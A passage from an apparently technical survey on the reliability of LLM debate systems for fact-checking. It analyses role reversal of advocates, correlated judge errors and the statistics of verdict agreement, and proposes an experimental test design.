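| Xu and colleagues | Speaking order or personality | Models, questions, number of rounds | Influence and accuracy |
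| Suttle and Lillis | Order in which the judge read the cases | The advocates' arguments | Verdicts |
| Zarei and colleagues | Order in which the judge read two summaries | The summaries | Verdicts |
| *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* | Which models proposed findings | Evidence, auditor | Correctness of verdicts |

Among these studies, only those by Mester and by Chowdhury and colleagues swapped the models playing the two opposing advocates. Neither counted how often the verdict changed, so none of the studies gives a flip rate for role reversal in claim verification.

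### Consistent arguments and consistent verdicts

PROClaim's consistency score measures the arguments, and a verdict can flip or hold at any score. On the heart claim, suppose both advocates accept the same medical facts and disagree only about which of the two readings of "associated" applies. They can swap readings without contradicting themselves about the evidence. But if GPT-5 mini explains its reading better in both debates, the panel will side with GPT-5 mini both times, and the verdict will flip.

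A verdict can also stay the same across both debates when an advocate contradicts itself. In the published case, DeepSeek-V3.2 treated raised biomarkers as definitive when it argued against the claim and as mere surrogate markers when it argued for it. The scorer noticed the shift and still gave the model 8 out of 10. A panel that relied on the autopsies could ignore both descriptions and reject the claim both times.

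*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found a similar gap between how arguments were rated and how persuasive they were. When a judge compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a model's prior beliefs as clearer and more relevant, and models tended to cite more evidence in them. Yet the same models were more persuasive when they argued in line with their beliefs. A score for the arguments, such as the one that raises confidence in PROClaim's formula, is therefore a poor substitute for checking which side wins.

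### How much an agreement is worth

Suppose a claim is either true or false, the judge always picks one of those verdicts, and each debate leads to the right one with probability p. If the errors are independent, both debates are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². For p = 0.8, these are 0.64 and 0.04, so the debates agree on 68% of claims and are right on 94% of those (0.64/0.68).

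Independence is unlikely when both debates concern the same claim, start from the same exhibits and go to the same judges. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two debates always go wrong on the same claims. Correlation adds the same amount to the chance that both are right and to the chance that both are wrong:

both right = p² + ρp(1 − p)

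both wrong = (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p)

agreement = 1 − 2(1 − ρ)p(1 − p)

accuracy when they agree = both right / agreement

A disagreement reveals an error in the first debate only if the second debate reaches the correct verdict. Disagreements therefore reveal a share p(1 − ρ) of the first debate's errors. The table gives the results for p = 0.8.

| Error correlation | Debates agree | Right when they agree | First debate's errors revealed |
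|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% | 40% |
| 0.83 | 95% | 82% | 14% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 0% |

At a given accuracy, the more often two debates agree, the weaker the evidence each agreement provides that the verdict is correct. If a system is right 80% of the time and 95% of its verdicts stay the same when the debaters swap roles, the reversal adds almost no information about whether a verdict is correct.

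The value of 0.83, from *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, is the error consistency between the 9B judge's single reading and the vote of five. For two equally accurate procedures, error consistency equals ρ. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 1 − 2p(1 − p) of claims and disagree on the other 2p(1 − p). ρ is the fraction of that disagreement that correlation removes.

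Different models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot responses. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. According to the formula, when two such judges, each 92% accurate, agree, they are right about 95% of the time, compared with 99% if their errors were independent.

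In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) studied a task closer to claim verification, in which models decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation among nine models was 0.39. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Much of the shared error came from the models answering "contradiction" too often.

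Adding more debates helps little if their errors are correlated. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues both estimate how many independent votes k correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, two debates provide as much information as 1.33 independent ones, and no number of debates can provide more than two independent ones would. Hossain and colleagues caution that this figure describes lost information and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

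These correlations are between judges, whereas a role reversal keeps the judges and changes the advocates. That could make the correlation higher, because a judge brings the same beliefs to both debates. Carro and colleagues gave some Claude Sonnet 4 judges sound background beliefs and others mistaken ones. In one form of debate, accuracy rose by 7.6 points for judges with sound beliefs and fell by 9.1 points for those with mistaken beliefs. If a judge starts with a mistaken belief, both debates may strengthen it.

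### Where the simple calculation fails

The two debates may not be equally accurate. PROClaim's second debates can be shorter than its first, and its Defense tends to carry over reasoning from its previous role. If the debates have accuracies p₁ and p₂, then

chance that the first is right when they disagree = ½ + (p₁ − p₂) / (2 × share of disagreements)

If the first debate's verdicts are 80% accurate, the second's are 76% accurate, and the two disagree on 16% of claims, the first verdict is right in 62.5% of the disagreements. If both were equally accurate, the first would be right in half of them.

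Agreement on "supported" can also be more or less reliable than agreement on "refuted". Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the claims are true and that a judge reaches the right verdict on 95% of false claims but only 65% of true ones, because it rejects claims too readily. Its overall accuracy is still 80%. Even if its errors are otherwise independent, two debates that agree on "refuted" are right 88% of the time, while two that agree on "supported" are right 99% of the time. PROClaim's judges reject claims too often, so the two kinds of agreement would need to be reported separately.

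Finally, when more than two verdicts are possible, the judge can give a different wrong verdict in each debate, so in some disagreements neither verdict will be right.

### Agreement measured on real claims

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* provides the counts needed to calculate accuracy for agreeing verdicts, but does not report that accuracy itself. The 9B judge was right on 62% of the 300 claims after a single reading. The table shows how accurate that reading was when a second procedure gave the same verdict on the same evidence.

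| Second procedure | Same verdict | Right when the verdicts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of five by the same model | 260 of 296 claims (88%) | 69% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 201 of 293 (69%) | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 197 of 294 (67%) | 69% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 141 of 293 (48%) | 60% |

Agreement with a different model was no better a sign of a correct verdict than agreement with more readings by the same model, and it occurred on fewer claims. The judge was slightly less accurate when it agreed with Nemotron than overall, probably because Nemotron answered "not enough information" on most claims and often both wrongly gave that answer on the same claims.

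On the 36 claims where the single reading and the vote differed, the vote was right on 16 and the single reading on seven.

Agreement with the Tribunal was more informative. Its certificates matched the judge's verdict on 132 claims, and 114 of those verdicts (86%) were right. Part of this accuracy came from the Tribunal leaving difficult claims undecided, since the judge was already right on 73% of all claims with a certificate. The Tribunal's agreement may also be more informative than another judge's because it reads quotation by quotation. Still, a system that accepted only matching verdicts would leave more than half of claims undecided.

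### What to do with a disagreement

Two figures describe any rule for accepting verdicts:

coverage = accepted verdicts / all claims

error rate among accepted verdicts = wrong accepted verdicts / accepted verdicts

If the 9B judge's verdict counted only when the vote of five matched it, coverage would be 87% and the error rate 31%. Requiring a matching certificate instead would give 44% coverage and a 14% error rate. Either coverage or error rate alone would be misleading, because a system can lower its error rate just by deciding fewer claims.

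The simplest response to a disagreement is to abstain. A system with p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5 that checks 1,000 claims would accept 840 verdicts, of which 120 are wrong, and abstain on the other 160. Without the second debate, it would accept 200 wrong verdicts.

Abstaining more often does not always make the remaining verdicts more reliable. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had a panel of model judges predict which of two versions of a product would do better in an experiment. Kappa, which here measures agreement with the actual results, was 0.14 when the panel decided every case. It was 0.29 when the panel decided only the cases with a clear margin of votes, which were 49% of the total. Requiring unanimity reduced that share to 25% without improving kappa, which was 0.27. The intervals around these values are wide, but the results give no reason to prefer the strictest rule.

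A system could also send the 160 disputed claims to a person. The original verdict is wrong on half of them, so if the person is always right, this is worthwhile when a check costs less than half as much as a wrong verdict. Only 14% of the original verdicts are wrong on the 840 claims where the debates agree, so a check on those would have to cost less than 14% as much as a wrong verdict.

Searching for more evidence makes sense when the debate records show a gap. In PROClaim, one debate may include a decisive study that the other lacks. The judges could then reread both records with that study added. If both debates used the same documents, the disagreement must come from the arguments or the judges, and a search is less likely to settle it.

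The number of further attempts needs a limit set in advance. If the judges are equally likely to give either verdict on a claim, each new pair of debates has a 50% chance of agreeing, and the chance that at least one of four pairs agrees is 94%. A system that stops at the first agreement would accept a verdict on nearly all such claims, and half of those verdicts would be wrong.

Adopting the second verdict is risky. *More Debate, Same Evidence* compared labels from a single model with those from a debate panel on three datasets. Where the two differed, the panel's label was correct in 54%, 50% and 30% of cases. Asking another model to settle the disagreement may not help either. Shu cites an experiment in which a model read the full debate record and could overrule the panel's majority, but only 42.7% of its changes were correct.

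A majority verdict can also hide a dissent that would have been a useful warning. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined AVeriTeC claims whose correct label was "conflicting evidence". A panel of three judges wrongly chose one side in 27 cases. The judges were unanimous in 14 of these, but in the other 13 one judge declined to choose a side and was outvoted. If the same judge dissents in both debates, the two majority verdicts agree and neither shows the dissent. A system that records individual votes could still send such a claim to a person.

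### A test of role reversal

Several studies have run parts of a suitable test. Zarei and colleagues compared swaps with unchanged reruns, Han and colleagues changed speaking order and titles separately, and *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* compared its Tribunal with a vote at a similar cost. No 2026 study appears to have combined these controls with swapping the opposing advocates.

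The test needs claims with known labels and a fixed set of documents for each. An experimenter would independently swap the models, the speaking order and a pair of neutral titles, which gives eight debates per claim.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows why factors such as speaking order also need to be varied separately. In its three-agent debates, an agent with false information seemed to influence the others strongly, but it always spoke last. When the researchers varied its position, the others adopted its answer in 0% to 17% of cases when it spoke first and in 24% to 62% when it spoke last, so much of its apparent influence came from the speaking order.

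The judges would give a verdict on each record without seeing the other records or one another's votes. The supporting case would come first in half of the readings and the refuting case in the other half.

#### Repeating debates without an exchange

Each of the eight debates also has to run more than once with its setup unchanged, because some verdicts can vary between identical runs much more than others. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 79 pairs of answers ten times each with identical prompts. It gave the same verdict all ten times for 82% of the pairs. The flip rate averaged 35% for the other pairs and 6.2% overall. One repeat per claim is enough to estimate the average flip rate, but identifying the unstable claims takes several.

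The effect of an exchange is the difference between two flip rates:

excess = flip rate after an exchange − flip rate after an unchanged repeat

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applies this correction to model judges. It counts a bias as established if the whole 95% interval for the excess is above five percentage points, absent if the whole interval is below that, and unclear otherwise. One judge changed about a tenth of its verdicts on repeated prompts, which left seven of its tests unclear.

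A flip rate alone can rule out chance only when it is above 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability r each time. Two independent decisions differ with probability 2r(1 − r), which is never more than 50%. A higher rate must therefore have a systematic cause, such as a preference for the first position. Below 50%, only the repeats can separate the effect of an exchange from chance.

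With several runs of each arrangement, an experimenter can also measure how much of the uncertainty about one claim comes from the exchange. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, split the uncertainty in a debate on mathematics problems into disagreement between agents and randomness within each agent. The same formula works for two arrangements of a debate:

uncertainty due to the exchange = H(average) − average of H(each arrangement)

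H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for an even split between two verdicts. Suppose the verdict is "supported" in nine of ten runs when model A argues for the claim, and in three of ten when model B does. The average rate is six in ten, which has an entropy of 0.97, while the entropies of the two separate rates average 0.68. Exchanging the models' sides accounts for the difference, which is 0.30 when calculated from unrounded values, or about three-tenths of the total. If both arrangements gave "supported" in six of ten runs, the total would still be 0.97, but the exchange would account for none of it. A single pair of debates cannot distinguish these cases, because its two verdicts would often disagree in either case, 66% of the time in the first and 48% in the second.

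#### Comparing reversal with a vote

The test also needs a vote among direct readings that uses as many tokens as the second debate. For PROClaim on the AVeriTeC claims, that is about 17 readings by the 9B judge. The vote could accept a verdict only when its margin passes a threshold, set on separate claims so that the vote and the reversal have the same coverage. Whichever method then has the lower error rate is better at identifying reliable verdicts. Signs of uncertainty within a single debate would also be a useful comparison, since *The Value of Variance* found that they reliably indicate when a debate has failed.

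The results for each method would include accuracy when two debates agree and when they disagree, separately for "supported" and "refuted". *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) also counts how many verdicts flip after the judge gave them at least 90% confidence. The same count would show whether stated confidence already identifies the verdicts that role reversal would change.

Accuracy on agreeing pairs covers only the claims on which the two debates reach the same verdict, and these are probably easier than the rest. Such selection can change a result substantially. When Awuni and colleagues measured how much judges favoured answers from their own model family, the estimate rose from 6.7 to 21.1 percentage points after they kept only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders. They do not treat the higher figure as a corrected estimate, because the selection also changed the mix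 of judges.

The sample size is the number of claims, however many debates each one has. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) makes the same point about judging a pair in two orders, since counting the two judgments as independent would double the apparent sample. With 300 claims, p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, about 252 pairs of debates would agree and 48 would disagree. The margin of error for accuracy would be about ±4 percentage points for the pairs that agreed and about ±14 for those that disagreed.

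#### A first step with existing records

PROClaim's three runs could provide a partial answer without any new debates. Each of the 120 claims has three first debates and three reversed ones, so having three judges give a verdict on each debate separately would take 2,160 judgments. Each judgment would use roughly 3,750 to 7,500 tokens, for a total of 8 to 16 million, compared with about 76 million for the original runs.

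Two debates in the same run share their opening exhibits, but debates from different runs may not. A fair comparison between pairs in which the models keep their sides and pairs in which they swap would therefore take both kinds of pair from different runs. For example, one could pair the first debate of the second run with the first debate of the third run, where the models keep their sides, and with the reversed debate of the third run, where they swap. The first run is less suitable because its accuracy was so different from the other two. Reversed debates may also be shorter than first debates, so a higher flip rate could partly reflect their length. Testing the effects of speaking order and titles would still require new debates.
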